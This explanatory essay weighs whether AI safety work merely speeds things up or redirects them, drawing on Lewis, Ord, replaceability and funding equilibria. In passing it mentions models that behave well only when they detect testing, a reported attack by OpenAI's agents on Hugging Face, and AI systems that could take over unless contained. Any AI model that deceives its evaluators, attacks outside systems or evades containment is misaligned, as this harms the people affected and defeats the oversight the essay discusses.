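# Speed-up and Redirection: Two Kinds of Counterfactual Impact in AI Safety

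## Arriving earlier and turning out differently

AI safety is research and policy work aimed at keeping artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm. Funders and researchers in the field often want to know how much a piece of that work achieved. One way to answer is to estimate its counterfactual impact, which is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. Work can have this impact in two ways, by making something arrive sooner that was coming anyway or by changing what arrives.

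An invented case shows how much these can differ. Suppose a group in Toronto publishes a test of whether AI models disclose their own mistakes. The test gives a model a long piece of office work in which mistakes are likely, then counts how many of them the model discloses in its final report to the user. Within a year, five companies run the test before every release. A group in Zurich, which had been working on the same problem without knowing about the Toronto group, sees the publication and drops its project.

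Now suppose Zurich was building the same test, with the same kind of task and scoring, and would have published it eight months later. The companies would have adopted it just as they adopted Toronto's. Two years on, nobody could tell from the companies' practice which group had published first. Toronto's contribution was to make the test available eight months earlier. That might be worth a lot if a bad model would otherwise have been released during those months, or it might be worth almost nothing.

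In a version of this case with one fact changed, Zurich's test would have asked the model directly whether it had made mistakes and scored whether the answer was true. A model can pass that test without ever volunteering a mistake. The companies would have written Zurich's test into their release procedures and built up years of scores on it, so they would have had little reason to switch. Without Toronto, they would be measuring honesty under questioning, and nobody would be measuring whether models disclose mistakes unprompted.

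Everything that actually happened is the same in both versions, including the publication date, the citations and the five companies. The versions differ only in the paper Zurich would otherwise have written. Settling which version is true therefore takes evidence about Zurich, because citation counts and adoption figures are the same in both.

The *baseline* is what would have happened without the contribution, in this case a world with Zurich's test but not Toronto's. *Lead time* is how much earlier a development arrived than it would have on the baseline, here eight months. A *speed-up* changes only the timing, so the same development arrives earlier. A *redirection* is a lasting difference in what people develop, what form it takes, or what outcome it has. Neither word implies an improvement, and Toronto's redirection did harm if Zurich's test would have been better.

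### The person, the contribution and the development

Asking whether a piece of work "made a difference" can mean at least three things. One is whether the test would have appeared on time if its lead author had taken another job. Another is what would have happened if the Toronto group had never done the work. A third is what the world would look like if nobody had ever built a test of this kind.

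The answers can differ enormously. Suppose Toronto would have hired someone else and finished six weeks later, while Zurich was eight months behind with the same test. Then the lead author brought the test forward by six weeks, the group brought it forward by eight months, and the development as a whole accounts for everything that disclosure testing ever catches. An easy mistake is to credit the lead author with the value of the whole development.

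In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, the philosopher Toby Ord warns of the same mistake on the scale of civilisations. He points out that a great acceleration of progress gets a very high value when compared with a history in which it never happens, which may be the wrong comparison if it would have happened later anyway. Agriculture arose independently in at least five parts of the world, so he thinks it was probably overdetermined, meaning that several independent causes would each have produced it. Whoever started it in one place made it arrive earlier. The phonetic alphabet, which he says occurred only once, is a better candidate for something that might not have come at all.

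But one person's impact is not always a small part of the group's. If measuring disclosure was the lead author's own idea, and her colleagues would otherwise have built what Zurich was building, she is responsible for most of the redirection.

### Whether, when and how

Philosophers ran into the problem of the waiting rival while trying to say what a cause is. In David Lewis's 1973 analysis, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* describes it, an event E causally depends on an event C when E would occur if C occurred and would not occur if C did not. This definition concerns only *whether* E occurs.

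Lewis (2000) explains why that is too little in *Causation as Influence*. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first. Without her throw, Billy's rock would have shattered the bottle a moment later, so the shattering did not depend on her, but she plainly caused it. Lewis calls Billy's throw a preempted alternative, or backup, and Zurich's project is also one.

Lewis thinks it is wrong to reply that Billy's would have been a different shattering, because we usually allow that the same event could have happened slightly later. He does accept this kind of reply in some cases. For example, the outlaw Ned Kelly would have died sooner or later without the hanging, but he would have died a different death. Lewis thinks the question of how much delay turns one event into another has "no determinate answer". To avoid it, he starts from a proposal by another philosopher,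 L. A. Paul, who counted as a cause anything without which the effect would have come later or not at all. Lewis widens this so that a cause can affect whether, when or how something occurs.

A speed-up affects *when* something happens. A redirection usually affects *how* it happens, and sometimes *whether* it does, if nothing of the kind would otherwise have come along. This match is useful, but causing something is still different from having counterfactual impact. Lewis discusses a contest in which Black makes a move, Red answers it and Red wins, though Red would have won more easily had Black done nothing. He holds that Black's move caused Red's victory and also that it didn't matter. Similarly, Toronto caused the companies to test for disclosure even if Zurich would have led them to do so a week later. It may be reasonable to give prizes to whoever caused something, but a funder deciding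 where the next grant does most good needs to know what would happen without it.

In Lewis's final theory, one event *influences* another if, across a substantial range of not-too-distant alterations of the first, the second would have altered as well. His example is a sergeant and a major who both shout "Advance!" to soldiers who obey the senior officer. If either one had stayed silent, the soldiers would still have advanced, so a simple with-and-without comparison doesn't distinguish the two orders. But if the major had shouted "Retreat!" instead, they would have retreated, whereas changing the sergeant's order would have made almost no difference.

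In the version where Zurich had the same test, removing Toronto causes only an eight-month delay. But if Toronto had decided to score something else, the companies might have adopted that and stuck with it. In that case, Toronto's choice of what to measure mattered far more than its decision to do the work, and an estimate that only considers removing the contribution would miss this.

We never know the baseline for certain, although the discussion so far has assumed that we do. Zurich might have run out of money. In the longer version of the paper, Lewis (2004) allows that most actual causes may only raise the chance of their effects, and a baseline is likewise better thought of as a spread of possibilities. If Zurich had a 70 per cent chance of publishing the same test after eight months, and otherwise nobody would have published one, then Toronto's impact was a 70 per cent chance of a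 speed-up and a 30 per cent chance of the whole development. The spread widens quickly with time. Lewis thought that historical counterfactuals over intervals of any length are too speculative for anyone to know much about them, and we should trust a claim about the next eight months more than one about the next thirty years.

### Beckstead's trajectory changes and Ord's vocabulary

The contrast between timing and direction entered the literature on doing good mainly through work on the very long-run future. In his philosophy dissertation, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, Beckstead (2013) describes the world's "development trajectory" as a rough summary of how the future will unfold, something like a set of graphs of wealth, technology, happiness and so on over time. Some good actions move the world along its trajectory faster, while others, which he calls *trajectory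 changes*, alter the trajectory.

Beckstead's examples are Thomas Edison and the US Constitution. If Edison hadn't invented the light bulb, someone else would have done so later, so the obvious benefits of his invention were having light bulbs sooner and somewhat faster development in general. The Constitution was written by a specific group of men who could easily have written a different one, and it has been hard to amend ever since. This persistence is an example of path dependence, the tendency of early events to settle which of several outcomes a process ends in. Beckstead says in a footnote that "the" trajectory is really a probability distribution over possible trajectories, but he uses the singular because the full phrase is cumbersome.

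Redirection is a more modest idea than trajectory change. *Past and future trajectory changes*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives three conditions for a trajectory change: its effects must be extremely long-lasting, it must not have been inevitable, and it must matter morally. Both definitions exclude anything that would have happened anyway a bit later. But redirection can be much shorter-lived than the Indian caste system, one of the post's historical examples, which has lasted for thousands of years. Toronto's software test redirects if it changes what companies measure for as long as they keep measuring this sort of thing.

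Writers also disagree about what "trajectory change" includes. Beckstead counts preventing an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, as an extreme trajectory change. William MacAskill, in a comment on the forum post *Existential risk, and an alternative framework*, says his book uses the term only for raising the average value of the future and treats civilisation's survival separately.

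Ord's wording can cause confusion because he uses "speed-up" for something else. He draws the value of humanity at each moment as a curve over time, and asks how an action changes the curve that history would have followed by default. An *advancement* shifts the whole curve earlier by a fixed amount, and is the closest thing in his scheme to Toronto's eight months. A *speed-up* is a lasting rise in the rate of progress, which puts the world further and further ahead of the default. For example, a society might achieve in 100 years what would have taken 101, and in 1,000 years what would have taken 1,010.

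His *gains* and *enhancements* permanently raise the curve, by a fixed amount and a fixed proportion respectively, and he gives a formula for the value of each. They come closest to redirection for the better. Only permanent improvements qualify, so Ord does not count a scientific discovery as a gain if someone else would have made it later.

### The problem of description

The two versions of the Toronto story are easy to tell apart because they were invented to be. But whether real work counts as speed-up or redirection can depend on how much detail we use to describe it.

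If we describe the test in enough detail, Toronto always changed something. Even if Zurich was building "the same" test, its version would have had another name and different tasks, perhaps 380 instead of Toronto's 400. Lewis found this problem in his own theory. If a cause is anything that alters the time or manner of an effect, then a poisoning victim's dinner helps cause the death by slowing the poison, and a distant planet helps break the bottle by pulling very slightly on Suzy's rock. He calls the result a flood of spurious causes. Small differences also grow over time. In *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), Ord notes that any substantial change to the future probably has large chaotic effects, like a butterfly's wings altering the weather. He adds that only a systematic change to the expected course of events could save the argument for progress he is examining.

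A coarse enough description of the outcome hides any difference Toronto made. Companies that sell AI models would sooner or later have tested them for honesty somehow. If the outcome is described only in those terms, disclosure and honesty under questioning count as the same development, and there was no redirection. The same reasoning would imply that nothing caused Ned Kelly's death, because he would have died eventually anyway.

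Lewis's answer to the flood is that we may neglect tiny differences, just as we call a box empty when it has a little dust in it. He adds that being a cause is a matter of degree, so Suzy can be much more of a cause than Billy. This works for rocks but less well for tests, where the size of a difference is a poor guide to its importance. Replacing all 400 tasks with new ones of the same kind is a big edit but might not change any company's decision, while adding one sentence that asks the model whether it made a mistake turns Toronto's test into Zurich's.

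A better remedy is to decide which differences matter before looking into what the rival was doing. For a test of this kind, the list might include what behaviour the test measures, whether a company can run it without its authors' help, and whether scores from different companies are comparable. Differences not on the list, such as the name, the authors or the exact tasks, don't count, however many there are. The contribution was a redirection if the later version would have differed on anything listed, and a speed-up if it would have matched on everything listed.

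The order matters because otherwise people can choose the description that suits them. Toronto's members will remember every design decision as crucial, and a sceptic will say that others would soon have had the same idea.

Two people may draw up different lists, but then they can argue directly about what matters in a safety test instead of appearing to disagree about what Zurich would have done. A more serious worry is that nobody can foresee everything that will turn out to matter. Beckstead makes this point about trajectory changes in general, many of which have no predictable significance. So people must be able to amend the list if they give their reasons, and they must apply any new item to every contribution under comparison, not only to the one it favors.

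### Four questions

The same four questions then apply to any contribution.

1. What exactly was the development? The answer names the thing at a fixed level of detail, with the list of differences that matter, and says whether the claim concerns a person, a contribution or the whole development.
2. Who else was close? Drafts, grant applications and half-built software are evidence here. A general feeling that the idea was obvious is much weaker, since many ideas look obvious once someone has published them.
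3. How much later would it have come? An honest answer is usually a range, with some probability that it would never have come.
4. Would the later version have been the same, and still have been useful? If the five companies had fixed their release rules in month five and refused to reopen them, Zurich's identical test would have arrived three months too late to be part of them. Toronto's eight months would then have decided what the companies test for, and a lead in time would have become a redirection.

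## What an earlier arrival is worth

The value of Toronto's eight months depends on what happens during them. Ord considers the largest case, in which everything humanity will ever do happens slightly sooner. The value of this speed-up is small compared with that of a lasting improvement, and it can be negative.

### Shifting the whole future

His calculation uses these symbols.

- v(t) is the value humanity produces per year at time t, where t = 0 is the present. Its value now is v0.
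- τ is the length of humanity's future in years.
- vτ is the value humanity produces per year at the very end.
- δt is the small amount of time by which everything moves earlier.
- δv is the amount by which a permanent improvement raises v(t).

The value of the whole future is the area under the curve v(t) from now until τ. What counts as value depends on one's moral theory. For a classical utilitarian, it is happiness minus suffering.

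We can cut the curve into three pieces. A is the thin slice from now to δt, B runs from δt to τ, and C is the thin slice from τ to τ + δt, as it would have been if humanity had continued. By default, humanity gets A + B. If everything moves earlier by δt, humanity skips A and starts on B immediately.

What happens next depends on why humanity comes to an end. Suppose the date is fixed, for example because the sun burns out. Then humanity finishes B with δt to spare and gets C as well, so the future is worth B + C and the improvement is C − A. Both slices are narrow enough to treat as rectangles of width δt, with heights of vτ and v0, so the improvement is roughly

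vτδt − v0δt = (vτ − v0)δt.

But faster progress might also bring forward humanity's end, if it leads sooner to a technology that destroys humanity soon after its discovery. Humanity then gets only B, with no spare time for C, and the change is −A, or roughly −v0δt. This is a loss as long as the present is worth having. In his essay on advancing progress, Ord compares it to skipping a good early track on an album that keeps getting better, so that the listener reaches the best songs sooner but hears one song fewer.

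A permanent gain raises the curve by δv in each of the τ years, so it adds δv·τ, which grows with the length of the future. The value of the shift doesn't grow this way because B is the same in both histories and cancels out, however long it is, leaving only the slices at the two ends.

Suppose v0 = 1, vτ = 10 and τ = 1,000,000 years. Moving everything one year earlier is worth +9 if the end date is fixed and −1 if the end also comes a year earlier. A permanent gain of 0.001 a year, a thousandth of what humanity produces now, is worth 1,000. If the future lasts a billion years instead, the shift is still worth +9 or −1, but the gain is worth a million. The shift is worth more than the gain only if the end date is fixed and the future is shorter than 9,000 years.

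A one-year shift would also be very hard to achieve. Ord suggests it might take roughly a year's effort from everyone alive, and he thinks even very well-chosen projects might shift things by only days.

He does not say which kind of ending is more likely, but he gives a reason why the gamble might still be good. If the final years are ten times as good as the present, as in the example, a 10% chance of a fixed end date is enough to break even, since 0.1 × 9 equals 0.9 × 1. More generally, the gamble has positive expected value if that chance is greater than v0/vτ.

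### What the calculation assumes

The calculation assumes that we can give each period a value and add up the values. That fits many moral theories but excludes some, such as the view that what matters is the average wellbeing of everyone who ever lives.

It also doesn't give value less weight just because it comes later. Ord follows most moral philosophers here, on the grounds that people matter equally whenever they live. If we discounted the future by 3% a year, the permanent gain of 0.001 would be worth about 0.03 instead of 1,000, and it could lose its advantage over a shift.

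A further assumption is that science, technology, institutions and morals all move forward together. Real projects speed up some developments more than others, which may change the order in which they arrive. That change in order can matter much more than the earlier arrival itself.

The negative result may not hold if the danger lies in remaining in a vulnerable condition, where every year carries some chance of catastrophe. The simple calculation compares two definite histories, each with a definite end, so going faster only moves the risk earlier. Leaving a vulnerable condition a year sooner would skip a year of risk. If the average year in the example is worth 8, the whole future is worth 8 million, and avoiding a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing nearly all of it is worth about 8,000, which easily outweighs a loss of 1. But if the danger lies in a step that humanity is going to take anyway,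 such as inventing a particular weapon, going faster just means taking the step sooner. Ord notes that the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the first kind of danger state risk and the second transition risk.

### When faster progress was coming anyway

A lasting rise in the rate of progress looks far more valuable than a single shift. For a fixed end date, Ord puts the value of the lasting rise at about (vτ − v̄)(1 − 1/γ)τ, where v̄ is the average value per year over the whole future and γ is how many times faster progress becomes. With v̄ = 8 as before, making progress 1% faster forever would be worth about 19,800.

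But that figure assumes the rise would otherwise never have happened. Suppose instead that the same 1% rise would have come anyway, 50 years later. Over those 50 years, the world gets about half a year ahead of the baseline. After that, progress is equally fast in both histories, so the lead stays the same. The whole effect is therefore a half-year shift, worth 4.5.

Ord thinks this is probably true of agriculture, since it arose independently several times. He is less sure about the industrial revolution, because scholars disagree about whether it would ever have happened if it had not started the way it did.

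### A model with a deadline

Toronto's test moved one thing earlier without moving the rest of civilisation, so we can't use the formula for shifting everything to calculate what the test was worth. The value of most safety work depends mainly on whether it is ready when somebody needs it. The model below is an invented illustration of this, and its numbers aren't estimates.

Suppose a safety method helps only if it exists by a particular day, such as the day a company decides whether to release a dangerous model. Speeding up the method then makes a difference only if that day falls between the earlier arrival date and the date the method would otherwise have arrived. If the day comes sooner, the method is too late even with the speed-up, and if it comes later, the method would have been ready anyway.

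Suppose the moment has a 15% chance of coming in any given year if it hasn't come already. The chance that it doesn't come within a year is then 0.85, so the chance that it doesn't come within four months is the cube root of 0.85, or about 0.947. A four-month lead therefore has about a 5% chance of including the moment, and an eight-month lead, like Toronto's, has about a 10% chance.

If having the method on the day it is needed would lower the chance of catastrophe by 10 percentage points, getting it four months earlier lowers that chance by about half a point. A method that nobody else would ever have produced would lower it by the full 10 points, about nineteen times as much, whenever that day came, assuming the method still worked by then. Half a point is still an enormous benefit if the catastrophe would end humanity. For a future of a million years, Ord equates moving everything forward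 by a year with raising the chance of survival by roughly one in a million.

The 15% is arbitrary. As Ord argues in *Broad Timelines*, there isn't enough evidence to pin down when AI will begin to transform the world, so it makes sense to try several values. For a method that is ready now, this table gives the chance that the transformation begins within the lead time.

| Yearly chance of the moment | 1 month of lead | 4 months of lead | 12 months of lead |
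|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.4% | 1.7% | 5% |
| 15% | 1.3% | 5.3% | 15% |
| 50% | 5.6% | 20.6% | 50% |

A nearer deadline makes each month more valuable, but only for work that can be finished in time. If a method arrives in two years instead of two years and four months, the chance that the moment falls within the four months gained is 3.8% when the moment has a 15% chance of coming each year, and 5.2% when that yearly chance is 50%. At 90%, it drops to 0.5%, because the moment will almost certainly come before the method does.

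Another bottleneck can reduce or eliminate the benefit of an earlier arrival. Suppose a method arrives four months earlier, but companies can't use it until they have built software for recording what their models do. If the software is ready three months after the method's early arrival, companies can use the method only one month sooner than they otherwise would have. If the software takes five months, they gain nothing, because they would have had to wait for it even if the method had arrived later. This applies only if the software's timing doesn't depend on the method's. If companies start building the software when they see the method, the software also arrives four months earlier, and they gain the full four months.

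The work may also bring the moment of need forward. Some safety methods make AI systems more useful, which may lead companies to develop or release powerful models sooner. Suppose a method arrives four months earlier but makes the moment of need come one month earlier. There is about a 4% chance that the moment falls within the method's remaining three-month lead. Every other safety project has one month less, which lowers its chance of being ready in time by about 1.3 percentage points. Three other projects of equal importance, due at about the same time, would together lose about as much as this one gained. If the moment came four months earlier, the method would gain nothing and the other projects would each lose four months.

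A related mistake is to hurry towards the final stage before artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI that can do roughly any intellectual work people can) because some safety research will only be possible then. *“Endgame safety” for AGI* compares this to having all safety researchers hibernate for some years and then go back to work. The researchers would do better to use those years for the research that is already possible and do the rest in the final stage.

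### If AI systems do the research

The lead time of much current safety work may end when AI systems can do the same work. Owen Cotton-Barratt and two colleagues make a similar argument about AI strategy, or research into what people should do as AI advances, in *Which questions can’t we punt*, published around the start of 2026. They expect AI to multiply the capacity for such research, and say this could make an extra piece of research today worth orders of magnitude less. The exceptions are work that helps before that happens and work that makes the AI assistance better or brings it sooner.

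Their rough guess is that capacity will reach 100 times today's level in five years, with a range of about 1.5 to 15 years. They would therefore postpone most work on questions such as how to govern AI far more capable than people, but still do a little now in case the forecast is wrong.

A member of Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, expects something similar for technical work. In the personal post *We should try to automate AI safety work asap*, the author predicts that AI systems as good as top human researchers will overtake almost all of the preparation people do now. The author expects this preparation to be only a speed-up, but still wants people to do it, because a head start of at least a few months or years would let each AI system immediately help make the next one safer.

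People have sometimes applied this reasoning selectively. According to *Claims about counterfactual value of interventions given AI assistance should be consistent*, a common view is that research on s-risks (risks of suffering on an enormous scale) has little counterfactual impact because well-behaved AI systems could do it later. The post replies that AI companies also plan to delegate alignment research (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) to AI, so anyone who discounts s-risk research for this reason should discount alignment research too.

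The size of the discount depends on how long the lead is and when the method is needed. Suppose AI systems would otherwise produce a given safety method in five years, the same guess as for strategy research. In the deadline model with a 15% yearly chance, there is a 56% chance that the method is needed within those five years. The chance is 22% for a lead of 1.5 years and 91% for a lead of 15 years. Work can therefore be well worth doing now even if AI systems would do it later.

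These figures assume that when the work is needed is unrelated to when AI researchers arrive, which is doubtful. If the danger comes well after they arrive, they may have time to do the work, and a human head start would then be worth little. But the first AI systems able to do safety research may also be the first that people have reason to distrust. In that case, people have to do some of the work before they can safely hand over the rest. The Apollo author makes this point about the order of techniques. If a model can tell when it is being tested, it may behave well only during tests, so methods for detecting this should come before tests of its intentions.

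Extra AI labour won't speed up other work much. The author's examples include improving physical security, changing how an organisation behaves, and persuading a company to use scarce computing power for safety. These can take months or years however many AI researchers are available, so time lost by starting late is hard to make up.

A different reply is that unfinished human research can affect what AI systems later work on. *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, from around April 2025, applies this even to theoretical work that people could not complete for decades. People can direct AI systems to continue a partly developed research programme, but without one they have to rely more on the systems' own judgement about what to pursue. If this is right, some work that looks like a small speed-up is really a redirection.

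It might redirect research for the worse, though. One commenter on the post warns that handing flawed theories to AI researchers could entrench bad ideas, and guesses that short timelines still make long-term theory ten times less useful. Another doubts that AI companies would use computing power for research their leaders don't respect. A third answers that outside researchers can do that research themselves as long as one leading company sells access to its models. These points make the redirection less certain, and it is hard to see how anyone could measure it yet.

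People who argue for delegation also tend to add human and AI work together. *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* (2025) proposes multiplying them instead, because people will have to direct AI researchers and judge their results. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people contribute 10 units and AI systems 1,000. One more human unit raises the total from 1,010 to 1,011 if the two add, but from 10,000 to 11,000 if they multiply. On this view, much of the value of research done now is that it teaches people enough to supervise AI research later.

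Which model is better depends on how long human judgement remains the bottleneck. A commenter on that post expects this period to be short, and would put present effort into methods for overseeing AI systems that people can't fully trust, since these would let researchers use stronger systems on every problem, including the ones they care about most.

Finally, the AI researchers may not arrive in time, or may not be good at the research in question. Ord thinks a lot depends on whether progress mostly needs steady incremental improvement, which current models may manage, or rare creative ideas, which they had not yet shown they could produce, according to Robert Wiblin's summary of an interview with him. In a reply to Cotton-Barratt, Ord finds it hard to be more than 90% confident that very large amounts of AI analysis will come in time. If present work keeps its full value only when that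 help doesn't come in time, and is otherwise worthless, 90% confidence still leaves it with a tenth of its value in expectation. Some projects are more than ten times as valuable as the alternatives before this discount, and those would still be worth doing.

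## Replaceability: who else would have done the work

Future AI systems are one possible substitute for today's safety researchers, and other people could do much of the same work now. *Replaceability* is the degree to which someone else would have done the work. High replaceability makes a contribution's impact smaller than it looks, by an amount that depends on what everyone affected would otherwise have done.

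### One job and the people around it

Suppose you take a job at a safety organisation and produce 100 units of useful work. The runner-up goes elsewhere and produces 60. If you hadn't applied, the runner-up would have produced 90 in the job, and you would have produced 50 somewhere else.

| | In the job | Elsewhere | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| You take the job | 100 (you) | 60 (runner-up) | 160 |
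| You don't | 90 (runner-up) | 50 (you) | 140 |

Your impact is 20. Counting only your output gives 100, and subtracting what the runner-up would have done in the same job gives 10. Both calculations leave out the fact that you and the runner-up would each be working somewhere, whichever of you got the job.

Small changes to the example can change the answer a lot. If the organisation would have left the post empty, the runner-up would produce 60 elsewhere whatever you did, and your impact would be 50. The runner-up may also have different priorities from yours. *Replaceability with differing priorities*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that if an equally suitable person would have filled the job you take, you may mostly be contributing to that person's priorities. If you think the runner-up's work elsewhere is worth nothing, taking the job reduces the total from 140 to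 100. In this example, taking the job does good only if the runner-up's other work is worth more than 40.

The chain can be longer, because the runner-up may displace someone else, who then displaces another person. In a field with more vacancies than suitable people, the chain ends when someone fills a post that would have stayed empty, so the field gains nearly a whole person's work. If there are more suitable people than posts, it ends with someone leaving the field, and the gain may be very small.

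In its early days, 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that do good, promoted the idea of replaceability in ways it later regretted. It sometimes suggested that people could just compare themselves with whoever would otherwise get the job, and that their direct impact was typically near zero. It also used this reasoning as a partial defence of taking harmful jobs.

In *'Replaceability' isn't as important as you might think (or we've suggested)* (2015), the organisation called this view misleadingly simple. Replaceability makes someone's true impact smaller than it appears, but half of a large impact is still large. Employers often say they struggle to hire, so the next candidate may be much worse, or there may not be one. The post also rejects replaceability as an excuse for taking a harmful job, since it is wrong to shoot someone even if a hitman is about to do it anyway.

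The post ends with an apology, because the simple view may have put people off jobs at high-impact organisations, including 80,000 Hours itself. 80,000 Hours still defends replaceability as an argument for earning to give (taking a well-paid job in order to donate). Few people give away 30% or more of their income, so probably nobody else would have made the same donation. But it now considers this a fairly weak reason to earn to give compared with, for example, the freedom to move donations to whatever is most urgent. It suggests that people considering a particular job ask the employer what it would do if it couldn't hire them.

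### Organisations and funders

We can do the same calculation for organisations. When Toronto published its test, it freed eight months of Zurich's work for something else, and whatever Zurich did with those months is part of Toronto's impact. Toronto did more good than the earlier publication date suggests if Zurich built another test that nobody else was working on, and less if the Zurich group broke up because it had lost its main project.

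For funders, the displaced resource is money. Suppose one foundation gives Toronto $1 million, and a second would have given the same amount if the first had refused. Toronto does the same work in either case, but the first foundation's grant leaves the second with an extra $1 million. The grant's impact is therefore whatever the second foundation does with that money, minus what the first would have done with its own. This could be close to zero if the two foundations have similar tastes, or negative if the first would have spent its money much better than the second.

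Replacement can be slow. If the second foundation would have taken a year to decide, the first has also brought the work forward by a year.

### When several contributors were each necessary

Individual counterfactual impacts don't have to add up to the total impact. Suppose two people start an organisation that achieves 100 units of impact, and neither could have done it without the other. Each then has a counterfactual impact of 100, so the sum is 200. With Suzy and Billy's rocks, the sum is too small, because neither throw made a difference to whether the bottle broke.

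In 1953, the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way of dividing up a total so that the shares always add up to it. Imagine that the contributors join one at a time, and that each gets credit for whatever they add when they join. A contributor's *Shapley value* is the average of this amount over every possible order. In a group of n contributors, the value for contributor i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)].

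The sum covers every set S of contributors that leaves out i, including the empty set. |S| is the number of people in S, and v(S) is what they would achieve by themselves. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S join before i, and the second is what i adds by joining them.

Whichever founder joins first adds nothing, and the other adds 100. Each joins second in half of the orders, so each gets 50. If five people had each been necessary, each would get 20.

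The shares are less obvious when some contributors are easier to replace than others. Suppose a test worth 120 needs a funder and one research group, and either Toronto or Zurich would do. The three could join in six orders. The funder adds 120 in the four orders where at least one group has already joined, so it averages 80 across the six. Toronto adds 120 only in the one order where it joins after the funder and before Zurich, so it averages 20. Zurich also gets 20, by the same reasoning. Counterfactual impact would be 120 for the funder and nothing for either group.

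Shapley values are good for sharing credit but can lead to bad decisions. If your co-founder has already committed, joining adds 100, which is better than an alternative worth 60 even though your Shapley value is only 50. But suppose you are both undecided and could each achieve 60 elsewhere. If each of you assumes that the other will join, you will both join and achieve a total of 100 instead of 120. You could avoid this mistake by comparing your Shapley values with your alternatives, but also by talking to each other and comparing the two plans.

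### Scientists who suddenly disappeared

The numbers so far are all invented. In real life we rarely see what would have happened without a particular person, so economists have looked for cases in which scientists disappeared for reasons unrelated to how their research was going.

In *Superstar Extinction*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008) studied 112 eminent life scientists in the United States who died suddenly while still active in research, at an average age of 57. They left out another 136 whose deaths colleagues could have anticipated. Using a list of American medical school faculty, they found about 47 co-authors for each scientist, or 5,267 pairs in all. They compared each co-author with a scientist who was at a similar career stage, had similar output up to the time of the death, and had worked with an eminent researcher who didn't die.

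After the star scientist's death, the co-authors' publication rates, adjusted for quality, fell by 5 to 8% on average and did not recover. If all 47 co-authors were equally productive, that loss equals the entire output of between two and four of them, in addition to the work the dead scientist would have done.

The researchers also tried to find out what the co-authors had lost. If they had mainly lost help with shared projects, close and recent collaborators should have suffered much more than others, but the difference was small and statistically insignificant. It also didn't matter whether the star had good connections at the National Institutes of Health, the main public funder. Co-authors who worked on topics similar to the star's lost more, as did co-authors of the most heavily cited stars. Azoulay and colleagues conclude that the stars had been a source of ideas that nobody replaced.

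Fabian Waldinger's study of Nazi Germany seems at first to support the opposite conclusion. In 1933, the new government passed a law removing Jewish and politically unwelcome scholars from public posts. Onozuka's (2012) Japanese review of the study, *大学学部内での研究者間ピア効果*, reports that universities dismissed 13 to 18% of their researchers within two years, including several Nobel laureates. Some departments lost more than half of their scholars, while others in the same university lost none.

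This let Waldinger (2009), in *Peer Effects in Science*, compare scientists who stayed in badly hit departments with those in departments that lost nobody. He collected data on physicists, chemists and mathematicians at all German universities from 1925 to 1938. He found no evidence that losing colleagues in their department made the remaining scientists less productive, even when those colleagues were very good.

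According to an earlier summary of *Peer Effects in Science*, however, professors' productivity depended strongly on having good co-authors, and the quality of the local department mattered a lot to doctoral students. So the American and German results fit together fairly well. Established scientists seem to suffer from losing the people they share ideas with, wherever those people work, but hardly at all from losing other colleagues in their department.

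For AI safety, this suggests that comparing two candidates' own output could miss a good deal of a strong researcher's impact. But these were established scientists, many of them exceptional, and the results may not apply to an average hire. Someone who declines a job, unlike a scientist who dies, can also usually keep sharing ideas from another job. And we can't tell from co-authors' falling output whether other people made the discoveries those co-authors didn't, since newcomers may enter a field after its leading figure dies.

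### If companies would soon pay for it anyway

AI companies are the most obvious replacement for outside safety researchers. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes how safety research has moved out of universities and into AI companies and well-funded non-profits. The companies also have commercial reasons to do some of this research, so Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023) suggest in *Safeguarding the safeguards* that governments and others acting in the public interest should choose alignment work that specifically reduces the risk of accidents or misuse.

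An argument from 2026 goes further by treating the amount of safety work as an equilibrium. Some safety work benefits a company by protecting its brand and helping prevent lawsuits and regulation. The company will keep paying for such work until another dollar spent on safety brings in no more than another dollar spent on making its models more capable. If outsiders do some of the work for free, the company can spend less before reaching that point.

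Suppose a company would have spent $10 million on testing whether its models follow harmful instructions. A charity pays for $2 million worth of the same tests, so the company spends only $8 million. The amount of testing hasn't changed, and the company has $2 million more to spend, probably on capabilities. If the charity publishes the tests, every company that uses them saves money.

The second part of the argument concerns warning signs, or visible failures that make people take the risks more seriously. OpenAI reported that its AI agents had probably carried out an attack in July 2026 on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On this argument, the attack and others like it gave companies much stronger reasons to invest in safety. More safety work then leads to fewer visible failures, so people worry less and eventually do less safety work. Safety work done outside the companies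 may therefore prevent failures that would have prompted other safety work, and so replace that work, even if no company was planning to do the same work.

Preventing a survivable accident now might even do harm. Suppose AI systems can't yet take over the world but will be able to later, and companies won't be ready by then unless something frightens governments into acting. Preventing the accident might then remove the best chance of a treaty. On this argument, the harm is small, because early accidents might also prompt work that prevents the bigger ones. Once AI systems could take over unless people actively contained them, good containment would matter a great deal, and a company could still learn from failures it caught internally.

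There are several exceptions to the argument. Ambitious alignment research that is useful only for much more capable systems doesn't save companies much money now or hide today's failures, and neither does research on how countries could verify a treaty. Political campaigning can help turn a warning sign into policy. AI companies might respond by spending more on lobbying, but that would at least cost them money. There is also a case for people who care about catastrophic risk working on company safety teams, since others might settle for making problems invisible.

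*Legible vs illegible AI safety problems* relies on a similar mechanism. Company leaders and policymakers are unlikely to allow the release of an AI system while they can see that it has unsolved problems, so solving the visible problems may remove their main reason to wait. One commenter objects that, with strong enough incentives, companies may release the system anyway. If so, leaving a visible problem unsolved would not delay the release, and the public would get a more dangerous system.

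A harsher view is that safety teams mainly make AI companies look safe, which weakens the case for restricting them. 80,000 Hours disagreed in a reply to *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research*, arguing that working at these companies, even in non-safety roles, can be the best career step for some people.

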